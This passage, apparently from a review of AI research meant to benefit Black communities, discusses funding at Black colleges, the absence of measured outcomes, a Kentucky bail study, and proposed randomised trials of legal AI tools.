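Their funding favours other work. Earl estimates that Howard University won about $15 million for computing research in 2020. Half came from the US defence department for work such as biometrics and cyber defence, while 1%, or about $150,000, was for research on online abuse of Black people. A single $7.5 million award for an AI centre could account for the whole defence share, so the 2020 figures may not be typical. However, Earl saw similar patterns at other Black colleges.

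A college that refused this money might lose staff and scholarships, and some of the harm would fall on its students. Earl suggests starting with funds the colleges already have for improving teaching and research, and he does not call for a complete refusal. His proposal is realistic but leaves the larger grants in place.

### Measuring effects on people

None of these projects has reported a measured effect on the people it is meant to help. The models of judges and sentences have accuracy figures, but nobody has shown that they shortened anyone's time in custody. Davis and colleagues offer proposals, as does Earl. Egede and colleagues report interviews, and Wang and colleagues have a plan for rating answers. This is common in early work, but it means supporters cannot yet say which programme helps Black people most.

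Research on bail suggests that a simple rule may sometimes free more people than a better prediction. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences without bail. The programme cut the total time that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and there was no clear change in re-arrests. Kentucky's risk score, which judges could ignore, had barely increased releases. The comparison is rough because the two policies covered different cases.

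Public defenders could test Meyer and colleagues' tool by giving its estimates to lawyers in a randomly chosen half of their cases and comparing the sentences. If sentences typically varied by about 50 months and the tool shortened them by five months on average, the trial would need roughly 3,200 cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should also compare the results by race, since a tool that helped only white clients could widen the racial gap in sentences.

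Restorative justice groups could use Wang and colleagues' assistant in some months and not others, again chosen at random, and record how long they spend on paperwork. Months after each case, they could ask both the person harmed and the person responsible whether the agreement had held and whether they had felt pressured to accept it. People who have been through the process should help choose these questions before the trial starts and have the power to stop the trial if the software does harm.
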